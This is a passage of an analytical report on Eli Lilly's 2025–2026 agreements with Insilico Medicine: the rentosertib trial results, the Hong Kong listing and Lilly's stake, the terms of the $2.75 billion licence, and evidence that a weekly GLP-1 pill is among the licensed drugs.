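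The investigators also measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after the deepest breath they can take. IPF normally reduces FVC over time, and the older approved drugs slow this loss but do not reverse it. After 12 weeks, FVC had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on 60 mg once a day and fallen by an average of 20.3 mL in patients on placebo.

A difference of 118.7 mL would be very good news if it held up, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true average, was 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. A rough calculation from those intervals gives a range of about −10 to +250 mL for the difference between the groups. That range just includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

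There are other reasons for caution. FVC depends partly on how hard a patient blows, so individual readings vary. Testing three doses also made it more likely that at least one would show a benefit by luck, although Insilico reported that the effect grew with the dose, as one would expect from a drug that works. The disease progresses over years, so a 12-week trial can't show whether the improvement lasts or whether patients live longer.

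The trial was much too small for its results to be "definitive clinical evidence" for Insilico's approach, though the company called them that in its August 2026 report. The results were a good reason to run a larger trial, and in May 2025 China's drug regulator had already given rentosertib its breakthrough therapy designation, a status for promising drugs against serious diseases.

### The move to Phase III

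In its November 2025 listing application, Insilico expected to start a combined Phase IIb/III trial in China before the end of that year, but it started a Phase III trial in July 2026 instead. In a press release that August, Insilico Medicine (2026) described it as a randomised, 52-week trial of about 320 patients. Both the number of patients and the duration are more than four times those of the Phase IIa trial. Recruiting that many people with an uncommon disease takes time, so results before 2028 seem unlikely.

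Insilico called the trial "global" in its press release but described it as a trial "in China" in its interim report, published eight days later. The narrower description is more plausible, at least for now, because Insilico's US application for oral rentosertib is inactive. The company got permission for a US Phase IIa trial in June 2023 and treated the first patient there in February 2024, but it later made the application inactive, citing a change in research strategy. It would have to reactivate the application before any American patients could join.

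Insilico is also developing an inhaled version, which China's regulator cleared for human trials in April 2026. It is meant to put more of the drug in the lungs and less in the rest of the body. If it does this in people, it might reduce side effects such as the liver problems, but the evidence so far comes from rats.

### How much of the credit belongs to AI

Insilico calls rentosertib the first drug to reach this stage with both a new target and a molecular structure that generative AI identified. The milestone is real, but "generative" overstates how the target was found. Chemistry42 generates new molecular structures, but PandaOmics, the program that ranked TNIK first, mostly scores existing genes using existing data.

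The Phase IIa result is evidence about the molecule and its target, but like the earlier laboratory tests, it provides little evidence about the software.

Learning whether AI raises the success rate would take results from many drugs. Suppose, again using invented percentages, that an ordinary drug has a 30% chance of a good Phase II result and that AI, if it helps, raises this to 60%. A good result is then twice as likely if AI helps, so one such result should move someone from even odds that AI helps to two to one. Seven good results from ten drugs should move them from even odds to about 24 to one. Insilico had only one Phase II result when Lilly signed, and it was encouraging but uncertain, so even two to one would be too high.

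Rentosertib was probably less important to this agreement than Insilico's publicity makes it look. Half of that drug's achievement was the discovery of a new target, and Lilly may well have brought its own targets. A preclinical candidate (PCC) is also several years away from a Phase II result. Lilly was mainly buying the ability to design a usable molecule against a given target, and the ten candidates that regulators had cleared for human trials are better evidence of that ability.

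### The Hong Kong listing

Insilico's shares began trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 30 December 2025. Three earlier applications, in June 2023, March 2024 and May 2025, had lapsed, according to The Bamboo Works, a news site about Chinese companies. Insilico applied for the fourth time in November 2025, the month in which it announced the Lilly collaboration. A new contract with one of the world's largest drugmakers can only have helped the application, especially as Insilico's revenue had fallen by 54% in the first half of the year.

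Insilico sold 94,690,500 shares at HK$24.05 each and raised HK$2.28 billion, or about $293 million. After expenses it kept about $260 million, nearly three times what it had spent on research and development in 2024. The listing was Hong Kong's largest biotech listing of 2025 by money raised, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Insilico Medicine lists on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026). Members of the public applied for 1,427 times as many shares as Insilico had set aside for them. In January 2026 the company issued another 14,203,500 shares at the same price, under an option it had given the banks running the sale.

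The proceeds from the listing mattered to Lilly as a customer because they made Insilico much less likely to run out of money partway through Lilly's work. Insilico had lost money every year from 2022 to 2024, and its largest customer supplied more than half of its revenue in each of those years. Losing one contract might have forced it to cut staff or drop projects.

Lilly also bought shares as a cornerstone investor, meaning it agreed before the public sale to buy a set amount at the offer price and hold it for a fixed period. Insilico had 15 such investors, who committed $115 million in total, according to Pandaily's *AI Drug Discovery Pioneer InSilico Medicine Launches Hong Kong IPO*, and this was Lilly's first investment of the kind.

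In its announcement of the share allotments, Insilico Medicine listed 1,617,500 shares for Lilly, the same number as for the Chinese technology company Tencent. Lilly's shares cost HK$38.9 million (about $5 million) at the offer price and made up 1.71% of the shares on sale, or 0.29% of the company. Unlike Lilly, most of the other cornerstone investors, including Tencent, received further shares in the main sale to institutions.

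Lilly's 0.29% stake gives it almost no influence over Insilico. Zhavoronkov alone held 7.64% after the listing. It is also not unusual for an Insilico customer to own shares. Fosun Industrial, part of the same group as Insilico's research customer Fosun, held 1.88%.

The shares almost certainly gave Lilly no right to Insilico's technology. Lilly bought the same ordinary shares as everyone else, which carry a vote and a claim on any dividends. In the allotment announcement, Insilico identified Lilly as both a customer and an investor but mentioned no right to its technology. Hong Kong's listing guidance also restricts what a company can offer cornerstone investors beyond guaranteed shares at the offer price. Lilly's access to Insilico's software and scientists came from its commercial contracts.

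Lilly's $5 million investment may have been mainly a gesture of support, since it equaled less than 0.04% of the company's research and development spending in 2025. Lilly's name on the list of investors probably reassured others who knew less about drug discovery.

Lilly had to keep its shares until 29 June 2026, so it was still a shareholder when it agreed to the $2.75 billion licence in March. Even if that news had doubled the share price, Lilly would have gained only about $5 million on paper, too little to affect a decision to pay $115 million upfront. Since the end of June, Lilly could have sold its shares without telling the public, because its stake is far below the 5% at which Hong Kong law requires shareholders to report their holdings.

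## March 2026: the exclusive worldwide licence

On Sunday 29 March 2026, less than five months after the research collaboration, Insilico Medicine announced a third agreement with Lilly in a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The agreement gave Lilly, for the first time, rights to drugs that Insilico had already designed for itself. Insilico described the terms in three short paragraphs and omitted many details, including the number of drugs.

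### The two parts of the deal

The licence gives Lilly the exclusive worldwide right to develop, manufacture and sell what Insilico called "potentially best-in-class, novel oral therapeutics in preclinical development for certain indications". (An indication is a disease or condition that a drug treats.) The agreement also covers research on new targets, which combines Pharma.AI with Lilly's knowledge of diseases and drug development.

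| | Licensed drugs | Joint research |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Drugs already in preclinical development | Targets selected by Lilly |
| Number | Not disclosed | "Multiple" programmes |
| Lilly's rights | Exclusive and worldwide | Not disclosed |

"Best-in-class" means better than other drugs that act on the same target, while a first-in-class drug is the first to act on its target. Nobody could know in March whether the licensed drugs were better than their competitors, because they had not reached human trials. But the phrase suggests that they act on targets other companies had also worked on. That would be typical of Insilico. On an earnings call in August, Insilico Medicine (2026) classed 27 of its 33 preclinical candidates as best-in-class and six as first-in-class. Zhavoronkov explained that large drugmakers tend to avoid a new target until a drug against it has worked in a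 Phase II trial.

The words "for certain indications" may just describe the drugs, each of which Insilico was developing for some disease. Or they may limit the licence, so that Lilly could develop a molecule for one disease while Insilico kept the right to develop it for another. The difference could matter a lot for a drug that works in several diseases. The first reading seems more likely, because two companies selling the same molecule would compete whenever doctors prescribed one company's version for the other's disease.

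Insilico Medicine has not named the drugs. It called them a "portfolio of programs" in its press release, so there are presumably at least two. The press has reported that one is a GLP-1 drug, but neither company has confirmed this.

### Lilly did not get Pharma.AI to itself

In the filing, Insilico applied the word "exclusive" only to the drugs and mentioned Pharma.AI only as a tool for the joint research. Reuters' *Insilico Medicine secures $2.75 billion drug collaboration with Eli Lilly* (2026) correctly describes an exclusive licence to preclinical oral drug candidates. HLTH's *Insilico Medicine Signs $2.75B AI Drug Discovery Partnership With Eli Lilly* (2026) incorrectly says the deal gave Lilly an exclusive global licence to use Pharma.AI.

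Lilly does not have exclusive use of Insilico's platform, which Insilico has continued to sell to others. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) shows that software revenue rose by about a third in the first half of the year. After the Lilly deal, Insilico also agreed to design drugs for SK Biopharmaceuticals of South Korea and Takeda of Japan.

Most of Lilly's $115 million upfront payment was probably for the drugs, although Insilico has not divided it between the licence and the research. TechTarget's *Eli Lilly expands Insilico pact with $2.75B AI drug discovery deal* correctly reported that Lilly was getting rights to drugs, but described the payment as the price of access to Pharma.AI. The most expensive subscription in Insilico's 2025 price list cost $525,000 a year, so $115 million would pay for more than 200 years of it.

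The exclusive licence stops Lilly's competitors from selling these molecules, but it doesn't stop them from using Chemistry42 to design different ones against the same target. Lilly may have got some protection against Insilico designing one for another company, as Exelixis did in 2023 with a licence that also covered Insilico's other compounds against the same target. Insilico did not mention such a clause in the filing.

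### Who owns the results of the joint research

Insilico also did not disclose who will own the molecules, patents and data from the new research programmes. Kartal Allen (2026) reported in *Eli Lilly and Insilico Medicine forge $2.75bn AI-driven R&D pact* that Lilly will own exclusive rights to "any of the candidates created from this agreement". This may well be true, but the filing describes exclusive rights only for drugs that already exist.

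The joint programmes look most like the collaborations in which Insilico keeps no rights. Lilly selects the targets, and it would be odd for Lilly to reveal them and then let Insilico sell the resulting drugs to a competitor.

Ownership may matter less to Lilly than control, which an exclusive licence to Insilico's patents would also give it. A more important unknown is what happens to a molecule that Lilly decides not to pursue. If the rights return to Insilico, it could license the molecule to someone else, but otherwise Lilly could leave it undeveloped.

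### What makes up the $2.75 billion

The upfront payment of $115 million is about 4% of the $2.75 billion total. The remaining $2.6 billion or so depends on milestones, and royalties are additional.

The companies gave no breakdown of the milestones, as BioSpace's *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico’s AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B* noted. The split matters because a drug is much more likely to reach development milestones than sales milestones, and reaches them years earlier. In Insilico's licence with Exelixis, sales milestones made up $775 million of the $875 million in possible later payments. If Lilly's milestones followed the same split, about $2.3 billion would depend on sales and about $300 million on earlier milestones.

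Sales milestones can remain unpaid long after a drug reaches the market. For example, Eli Lilly already sells Ebglyss, an eczema drug it licensed from Roche, but its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter reports that the company could still owe Roche up to $975 million in sales milestones at the end of March.

Insilico has not published the royalty rates for the Lilly deal. On the August call, it said the rates in most of its deals range from high single digits to the mid-teens. Lilly pays the Japanese drugmaker Chugai similar royalties, from mid single digits to the low teens, on sales of the pill Foundayo.

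If one of Insilico's drugs sold $2 billion a year and the royalty averaged 10%, Insilico would earn $200 million a year, or $2 billion over ten years, which is three-quarters of the deal's milestones. Insilico could therefore earn more than $2.75 billion, but it should expect far less because most drugs fail.

### Why the November figure is not comparable

Insilico Medicine counted royalties in its $100 million total for November 2025 but not in the $2.75 billion total for March, so the more than 27-fold increase in under five months is not a reliable measure of how much the relationship grew. BioSpace's report on the March deal added to the confusion by putting royalties on top of the November figure too.

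The method can substantially change a deal's announced value. Suppose a customer agrees to pay up to $60 million in upfront and milestone payments, and the seller expects another $45 million in royalties. The seller could announce a deal worth "over $100 million" using the November method, or "up to $60 million, plus royalties" using the March method.

The November agreement was for research only, while the March total covers both research and existing drugs. Insilico has not said how much of the March total is for each.

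The upfront payment Lilly agreed to in March was about as large as the minimum total Insilico had announced for the entire November agreement, including royalties. This doesn't give a precise growth rate, but it shows that Lilly was now willing to risk much more money before seeing any results in people.

### The costs and risks that moved to Lilly

Until March, Insilico paid to develop these drugs and bore the risk of failure. Under the licence, Lilly presumably pays for most or all of the remaining safety studies, manufacturing, human trials and applications for approval. In his interview for *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration*, Zhavoronkov confirmed that Lilly would lead later development and sales. The companies have not disclosed whether Insilico still carries out or pays for some of the preclinical work, as it does under one of its licences with Stemline.

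Developing a new drug typically costs over $1 billion, and about 90% of candidates fail, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Profluent Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.25 Billion* (2026). If Lilly licensed five drugs, each with an independent 10% chance of approval, there would be a 59% chance that all five fail. If they did, Lilly would have spent $115 million, plus some early milestone payments and the cost of the trials, without getting a drug to sell from the deal.

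The risk of failure before human trials may be lower than usual. Zhavoronkov said on the August call that none of Insilico's candidates had failed in the safety studies that come before a first trial, whereas the industry should expect to lose about 30% at that stage. By then, regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials. At a 30% failure rate, all 13 would get through only about 1% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain the record.

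It may partly reflect how Insilico chooses its candidates, though. Insilico usually tests a molecule for 28 days in at least two animal species before nominating it, so some molecules that would have failed later never become candidates. Other candidates may have stalled without Insilico counting them as failures. Most drugs that fail do so in human trials, and Lilly now bears that risk.

Insilico gave up the chance to develop the drugs further and sell them for more later, and it now depends on Lilly's continued interest. On the same call, Zhavoronkov said that a large drugmaker can sometimes be the wrong buyer, because it may have 100 programmes and push a drug down its list of priorities after Phase II. Lilly could do this if one of its own drugs looked better, and Insilico would then keep the upfront payment but lose its chance at most of the milestone payments.

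Lilly chose the targets for the joint research, so it bears more of the risk that a target turns out to be useless. Insilico bears more of the risk that it can't design a good molecule. How they share the cost is not public.

### The reasons each company gave

Andrew Adams, Lilly's group vice president for molecule discovery, called Insilico's technology "a powerful complement" to Lilly's expertise in clinical development. He said the deal would let Lilly "explore novel mechanisms" and find promising candidates faster. Both reasons fit the joint research better than the licence, because the licensed drugs have already been found and probably act on known targets. Adams did not explain why Lilly wanted those drugs, and doing so might have revealed what they were.

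In the same press release, Zhavoronkov called the deal "a testament to the power of AI" and emphasised Insilico's ability to find targets that drive several diseases. A drug against such a target could win approval for one disease and then for others. Tirzepatide, the active ingredient of Mounjaro and Zepbound, won approval for diabetes and then for obesity.

In an interview for STAT's *AI drug developer Insilico Medicine and Lilly ink commercialization deal*, he said that Lilly was the only company better at AI than Insilico, and that "nobody is better than them" in the disease areas of the licensed drugs. This was partly flattery of a new customer, and he also said how happy Mounjaro made him. But if Lilly really is better at AI, it paid $115 million for a particular set of finished molecules it couldn't get elsewhere, since it had little reason to pay that much for Insilico's software.

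Zhavoronkov explained his commercial motive more clearly on the August call. He said that drugmakers spend little on software for early research and that AI models go out of date within weeks, so "the real value is in the drugs". He expected Insilico's main business to be discovering drugs with AI and licensing them out.

### "From tools to collaboration to assets"

Asked in *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration* what had changed since Lilly's earlier work with Insilico, Zhavoronkov said the progression showed growing confidence "not just in the platform, but in the output of the platform". He stressed that Lilly was getting rights to specific drug candidates as well as access to technology.

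It is less clear whether each step led to the next. Insilico takes 12 to 18 months on average to produce a preclinical candidate, and the November collaboration was less than five months old when the companies announced the licence. The collaboration had almost certainly not produced a candidate by then, so Lilly must have based its decision on data about the licensed drugs, and perhaps also on its experience with the software and Insilico's record with other customers.

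The timing of the negotiations also suggests that the research collaboration was not a trial run for the licence. Zhavoronkov said on the August call that it usually takes about nine months, and sometimes six, to close a deal after showing a drug to possible buyers. If that was true here, Insilico first showed Lilly these drugs between about June and September 2025, before the two companies announced the collaboration, so Lilly may have been considering both deals at once.

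Garri Zmudze, whose firm LongeVC invested early in Insilico, said the deal proved that AI platforms can consistently turn science into commercial partnerships. One more deal is some evidence of that, and also evidence that the drugs looked good to a demanding buyer. Zhavoronkov said that 60 to 100 people or more usually examine a molecule before a company licenses it. But Lilly's decision to license the drugs doesn't show that they will work in people, or that chemists without AI could not have designed them.

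### How investors reacted

Insilico's shares closed at HK$57.20 on the Friday before the announcement, more than double their price at the December listing, according to HealSecurity's *Lilly Grows AI Footprint with Up-to-$2.75B Insilico Collaboration*. They rose by as much as 15% when trading opened on Monday 30 March, their biggest intraday gain in nearly two months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insilico Shares Surge on AI Drug Development Deal with Eli Lilly* (2026).

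Insilico had roughly 570 million shares, so a 15% rise added about $600 million to its market value. That is more than five times the upfront payment but less than a quarter of the headline value. Investors evidently expected Insilico to receive some of the milestones and royalties, but far from all of them.

The 15% rise in Insilico's shares is only a rough guide to what the deal was worth, partly because it was a peak and not a closing price. Investors may also have already expected a deal with Lilly, and some may have bought shares because Lilly's choice made Insilico's other drugs look better. Insilico also published its annual results on the same evening as the deal, but these probably did little to lift the shares, since revenue had fallen by about a third and the company had lost $335 million. Of that loss, $297 million was an accounting effect of its investors' shares rising in value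 before the listing.

### How much Lilly committed itself to

Small (2026) put the full amount in the headline, *Pharma Giant Eli Lilly Is Paying $2.75 Billion for Drugs*, but explained in the article that most of it is conditional. Kartal Allen described Lilly as "committing itself" to the milestones. STAT used the industry term "biobucks" for money that a company receives only if its drugs succeed.

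The sceptics have the stronger argument. Lilly is legally obliged to pay each milestone if a drug reaches it, but it can normally avoid the later ones by stopping work on the drug. Lilly records a milestone that falls due before approval as an expense only when its triggering event occurs, so it did not have to book $2.6 billion of costs when it signed.

Lilly made a firmer commitment in the same month when it paid about $1.2 billion in cash for Ventyx Biosciences, which was developing oral drugs for inflammatory diseases. The headline value of the Insilico deal was more than twice as large, but the payment due at signing was only about a tenth of the Ventyx price.

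Insilico's other deals also show that a headline value is a poor guide to early payments. The French drugmaker Servier paid $32 million upfront in January 2026 in a collaboration worth up to $888 million, according to pharmaphorum's *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn into Insilico alliance*. That is also about 4% of the headline value. The later agreement with SK Biopharmaceuticals has a headline value of more than $2.5 billion, nearly as much as Lilly's, but includes at most $18 million in upfront and near-term payments, at most a sixth of the amount in Lilly's deal.

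By the end of June 2026, Insilico had realised $308 million from deals with a combined headline value of about $11 billion, or roughly 3%. That comparison is a little unfair, because Insilico signed about $7.3 billion of those deals in 2026. But even if all $308 million had come from the older deals, it would be only about 8% of their headline value. Some drugs from the older deals are still in trials and could earn much more.

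The $115 million is a more reliable measure of Lilly's interest, though it was a small sum for Lilly. It bought Lilly the right to keep investing in several drugs if early results are good and to stop if they are not. That is a sensible way to buy unproven drugs, even if Lilly doesn't expect most of them to succeed.

### What happened to the earlier agreements

Insilico did not mention the 2023 software licence or the November 2025 research collaboration in the filing. No public source makes clear whether the new agreement replaced them, incorporated them or runs alongside them.

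The software licence was probably still running in March 2026. HealSecurity's article, first published in the trade publication GEN, described Lilly as one of the outside partners using Chemistry42's Generative Chemistry program, though the reporter may have relied on an old customer list. The new agreement could also include some use of the software, since Lilly's and Insilico's scientists will be working together, but Insilico has not said that it does.

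It is harder to tell whether the November collaboration remained separate or was absorbed into the March deal, because both agreements involve Insilico designing molecules for Lilly. The companies could have moved the November targets into the new programmes. In its interim report, Insilico cited Lilly as an example of "repeated collaborations", which is consistent with either possibility. Separate contracts seem somewhat more likely, since Insilico gave the March deal its own total and did not announce any change to the earlier one.

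How much Lilly could pay in total depends on whether the agreements are separate. If they are, the November money comes on top of the $2.75 billion. If the new agreement absorbed the old one, adding the two figures would count some payments twice.

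## Which drugs Lilly licensed: the evidence for a GLP-1 pill

One of the drugs Lilly licensed is very probably an experimental once-weekly pill that activates the receptor for GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound act partly through the same receptor. Insilico has not confirmed that Lilly licensed the pill, and there is much less evidence about the other drugs in the deal.

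### The newspaper report and the pipeline charts

The only direct evidence that Lilly licensed a GLP-1 drug is a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that Lilly would acquire exclusive rights to sell a GLP-1 drug for diabetes. The report appeared before Insilico announced the deal, so the sources evidently had inside knowledge, which makes their account of the drug more credible. According to pharmaphorum, the Financial Times said the deal "includes" a GLP-1 drug, so it may cover other drugs too.

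Insilico's own pipeline charts support the report. *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026), which the company published on the evening of the deal, includes a 23-row chart of its programmes. The chart shows that Insilico had given up all its rights to only three programmes, which matches the three cancer drugs it had licensed to Exelixis and Stemline. By elimination, the chart still listed Insilico as holding the worldwide rights to the GLP-1 drug, presumably because the company had prepared the chart before signing with Lilly.

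Insilico then changed the entry. When STAT covered the deal, it noted that Insilico had recently updated its pipeline webpage to show a GLP-1 candidate licensed to an undisclosed partner. In its August 2026 chart, Insilico Medicine again gave the partner as undisclosed and listed no territory where it kept rights itself. It described the drug as a "long half-life agonist for once-weekly administration". (An agonist activates a receptor, and an antagonist blocks it.)

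Lilly is perhaps 95% likely to have the weekly drug, given the Financial Times report and the deals Insilico announced around that time. Only Lilly's gave a partner worldwide rights to unnamed preclinical pills. The partner could still be another company, because Insilico does sign licences with companies it doesn't name. In 2025 it licensed the Greater China rights to a pain drug to a partner it still lists as undisclosed. It also works with the Chinese drugmaker Qilu on heart and metabolic disease, but it describes that agreement as a research collaboration.

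Zhavoronkov's comments add little. He declined to tell STAT which drugs Lilly had licensed. In *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration*, he said that Insilico does not comment on specific assets, but that public reporting suggested "a GLP-1–related program may be part of the broader portfolio licensed". He neither confirmed nor denied the reports, though he would have had little reason to repeat them if he knew they were wrong. On the August results call, Insilico Medicine cited GLP-1 drugs as a model for its own ambitions but did not name any drug that Lilly had licensed.

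The sources differ slightly on which disease the drug is meant to treat. The Financial Times reported a diabetes drug, Insilico's chart lists "metabolic diseases", and Insilico's earlier publicity emphasised weight loss. These descriptions are easy to reconcile, since GLP-1 drugs treat both diabetes and obesity, and companies often seek approval for one before the other.

### Why one GLP-1 pill would not make a portfolio

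Insilico called the licensed drugs a "portfolio", and Zhavoronkov spoke of drug candidates, in the plural, "across selected disease areas". A single GLP-1 pill could cover several diseases, but these descriptions imply that Lilly licensed more than one drug.

The best list of possible companions is from November 2025, when Insilico Medicine presented eight experimental pills for heart and metabolic disease, including a daily and a weekly GLP-1 drug. Comparing that list with the August 2026 chart shows which pills Insilico had kept.

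| Drug | Stage in November 2025 | Rights in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 agonist, weekly | Not yet a preclinical candidate | Undisclosed partner |
| GLP-1 agonist, daily | Safety studies before human trials | Not on the chart |
| Amylin and calcitonin agonist | Early chemistry | Not on the chart |
| GIP receptor antagonist (ISM0676) | Lead optimisation | Insilico, worldwide |
| Lp(a) inhibitor (ISM0900) | Lead optimisation | Insilico, worldwide |
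| APJ agonist | Lead optimisation | Insilico, worldwide |
| NR3C1 antagonist (ISM6200) | Close to a preclinical candidate | Insilico, worldwide |
| NLRP3 inhibitor (ISM8969) | Safety studies before human trials | Shared equally with Hygtia Therapeutics |

Insilico still held all or half of the rights to five of the eight. If Lilly's portfolio came entirely from this group, it could contain only the other three: the two GLP-1 pills and the amylin drug, which imitates another hormone that reduces appetite.

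The daily GLP-1 pill is the most plausible drug for Lilly to have licensed alongside the weekly one, because a company licensing one compound often wants the seller's other compounds against the same target, as Exelixis did in 2023. But the daily pill's absence from the August chart is weak evidence that Lilly has it, since it was already missing from the March chart, where Insilico still listed the weekly pill as its own. Insilico may have stopped work on the daily pill.

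The other drugs could also come from outside this group, because Insilico's charts show only selected programmes. In March, Insilico listed a breast cancer drug that blocks the protein CDK4, but it was gone from the August chart. Although Lilly already sells Verzenio, which blocks CDK4 and a related protein, it probably didn't license this drug, because Insilico left the weekly GLP-1 pill on the chart after licensing it. More likely, Insilico dropped the CDK4 programme or preferred to show other drugs.

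### The metabolic drugs that Insilico kept

ISM0676 blocks the GIP receptor, while Lilly's tirzepatide activates both the GIP and GLP-1 receptors. Yet both approaches seem to help with weight loss. One proposed explanation is that constant activation makes the GIP receptor less responsive, so activating it has a similar effect to blocking it.

In obese mice carrying the human GIP receptor, ISM0676 reduced body weight by 10.4% after 27 days, while untreated mice gained 3%, according to Insilico Medicine. Mice that also received semaglutide, the GLP-1 drug in Novo Nordisk's Wegovy, lost 31.3%. Semaglutide alone also makes obese mice lose a lot of weight, so ISM0676 accounts for only part of the 31.3%. Insilico Medicine nominated a second GIP receptor antagonist, ISM1354, in *Breaking the Safety Barrier* (2026), published on 30 September. The company was evidently still investing in this approach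 six months after the Lilly deal.

ISM0900 lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle that raises the risk of heart disease. People mostly inherit their Lp(a) level, and diet has little effect on it. Insilico reported that ISM0900 worked better in monkeys than muvalaplin, Lilly's experimental Lp(a) pill. Insilico therefore kept a drug that could compete with one from Lilly, its largest customer.

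The APJ agonist activates a receptor involved in heart function and metabolism. Insilico reported that an early version lowered blood sugar and body weight in obese mice and raised their proportion of lean tissue. It could therefore be useful alongside GLP-1 drugs, because people who lose weight on them lose some muscle as well as fat.

Lilly may have passed over several of these drugs because it already had something similar. It has tirzepatide for the GIP receptor and muvalaplin for Lp(a), and Ventyx, which it bought in March, was developing NLRP3 inhibitors. This is only a guess, and the fact that Lilly also had its own GLP-1 pill counts against it.

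### How a GLP-1 pill differs from an injection

After a meal, the gut releases GLP-1, a hormone that makes the pancreas produce more insulin when blood sugar is high, slows the emptying of the stomach and reduces appetite. GLP-1 is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, and enzymes in the blood destroy most of it within minutes. Semaglutide and tirzepatide are also peptides, but chemists modified them to resist those enzymes and attached a fatty chain that binds to a protein in the blood, so the drugs last long enough to be injected once a week.

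Peptides work poorly as pills because the stomach and gut digest them much as they digest protein in food, and the molecules are too large to pass easily through the gut wall. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as a pill with an ingredient that helps absorption, but most of each dose still doesn't reach the bloodstream. The full daily dose for obesity is 25 mg, or 175 mg a week, compared with 2.4 mg a week for the standard injection. Patients also have to take it on an empty stomach and wait half an hour before eating.

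A small-molecule agonist activates the same receptor but isn't a peptide. Lilly's orforglipron, for instance, is about a fifth the size of semaglutide. Digestive enzymes don't break it down, and patients can take it with or without food. Small molecules are also usually cheaper to make in bulk, and the pills don't need an injection pen or refrigeration.

The main disadvantage of small molecules is that they are more likely to have harmful effects elsewhere in the body. The liver has to process many of them, and they can bind to proteins that a large peptide would never fit. Pfizer stopped developing two GLP-1 pills, lotiglipron in 2023 and danuglipron in 2025, after signs of possible liver harm. Orforglipron's success shows that such harm isn't inevitable, but developers still have to show that each new molecule is safe.

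### What a long half-life allows

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it. If the half-life is T days, the fraction left after t days is (1/2)^(t/T). The table below shows this fraction for three half-lives.

| Half-life | Left after 1 day | Left after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 63% | 4% |
| 3 days | 79% | 20% |
| 7 days | 91% | 50% |

If a drug has a half-life of 1.5 days, a daily pill keeps the amount in the body fairly steady. With a weekly pill, the amount just after a dose would be about 25 times the amount just before the next one, so the patient might feel sick at the start of the week and hungry by the end. If the half-life were seven days, the amount just after a weekly dose would be only twice the amount just before the next one.

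Half-life depends on how widely the drug spreads through the body and how fast the body clears it. For a simple drug, it equals 0.693 times the volume of distribution (a measure of that spread) divided by the clearance. Halving the clearance doubles the half-life and halves the dose needed to maintain a given average blood level. The smaller dose matters a lot for a weekly pill, which has to contain a week's supply.

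A weekly pill would be more convenient than a daily one, and some patients might be more likely to keep taking it. But if it caused a bad reaction, the drug would take weeks to leave the body. With a seven-day half-life, about 6% of the last dose would remain after four weeks. That delay could be dangerous if the drug harmed the liver, so a weekly pill probably has to be safer than a daily one to be acceptable.

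### What Insilico has published about its compounds

Insilico has published descriptions of its two GLP-1 pills but almost no numbers. In November 2025, it reported that the weekly pill had high solubility, "extremely low" clearance and a long predicted half-life. It said these properties supported weekly dosing, with weight loss "comparable or superior" to that from existing daily pills. It did not give the predicted half-life, the dose, or how much weight animals lost.

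Insilico's half-life figure is a prediction. Before human trials, scientists estimate a drug's half-life in people from animals and human liver cells, and the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. If Insilico predicted seven days and the true figure were three, only 20% of a dose would remain after a week instead of 50%. The drug might then work better as a daily pill, which would remove its main advantage over orforglipron.

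Animal results for weight loss also need careful interpretation. Several small-molecule GLP-1 drugs, including orforglipron, barely activate the mouse version of the receptor, so scientists test them in monkeys or in mice with the human version. Tests in these mice can show that a drug activates the receptor and reduces appetite, but they poorly predict how much weight people will lose or how many will stop treatment because of nausea.

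Insilico also called both compounds "fully biased". When a drug activates the GLP-1 receptor, the receptor can send its main signal through a G protein. It can also attract another protein, β-arrestin, which helps switch the signal off and pull the receptor into the cell. A biased agonist triggers mostly one of these responses. Insilico presumably meant that its compounds favor the G protein response, which might keep the drug effective for longer. Orforglipron is biased in the same way, so this would not distinguish Insilico's compound from it.

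The weekly pill was at a very early stage when Lilly licensed it. In November 2025, Insilico described both GLP-1 pills as preclinical candidates in one passage, but its detailed list put the weekly one just before that stage. Insilico Medicine (2026) included a GLP-1 drug among six new preclinical candidates in the slides for its annual results. If that was the weekly pill, it became a candidate only a few months before the deal, and most of the safety studies required before human trials had probably not been done yet.

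Lilly will have seen far more data than the public has, and its chemists know this type of drug unusually well. Lilly's decision to license the pill is therefore better evidence of its quality than anything Insilico has published.

### Lilly's own daily pill

Orforglipron is a small-molecule GLP-1 agonist that patients take once a day. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for obesity in April 2026, days after the Insilico deal, and Lilly sells it as Foundayo. Lilly licensed the drug from Chugai in 2018 for $50 million upfront, before any human trial, so it had already succeeded once with this kind of purchase.

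In its main obesity trial, ATTAIN-1, Lilly randomly assigned 3,127 adults without diabetes to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 72 weeks. Those on the highest dose lost an average of 11.2% of their body weight, compared with 2.1% on placebo. Depending on the dose, between 5.3% and 10.3% of patients on the drug stopped treatment because of side effects, compared with 2.7% on placebo.

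Injected tirzepatide works considerably better. In a similar trial of the same length, patients on its highest dose lost an average of 20.9% of their body weight. If Insilico's weekly pill only matched existing daily pills, it would cause about half as much weight loss as Lilly's best injection.

Another daily pill has produced results close to orforglipron's. Gardner (2026), in *Kailera says obesity pill succeeds in late-stage trial in China*, reported weight loss of about 10% over ten months, with rates of stomach and bowel side effects that "alarmed" one analyst. The two drugs' trials differed in patients and length, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if most GLP-1 pills lead to about 10% weight loss, companies will have to compete on side effects, price and convenience, and a weekly pill would be clearly more convenient.

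### Why Lilly might want a second GLP-1 pill

Lilly has not explained why it would want another GLP-1 pill, so its motives are a matter of inference.

The most plausible explanation is that Lilly wants a successor to orforglipron. A drug that was still preclinical in March 2026 is unlikely to reach patients before the early 2030s. By then there will probably be several daily pills on the market, and Lilly will be thinking about the end of its patents on orforglipron. A weekly pill could give patients a reason to stay with Lilly. It might also suit people who have lost weight on tirzepatide and want an easier way to keep it off.

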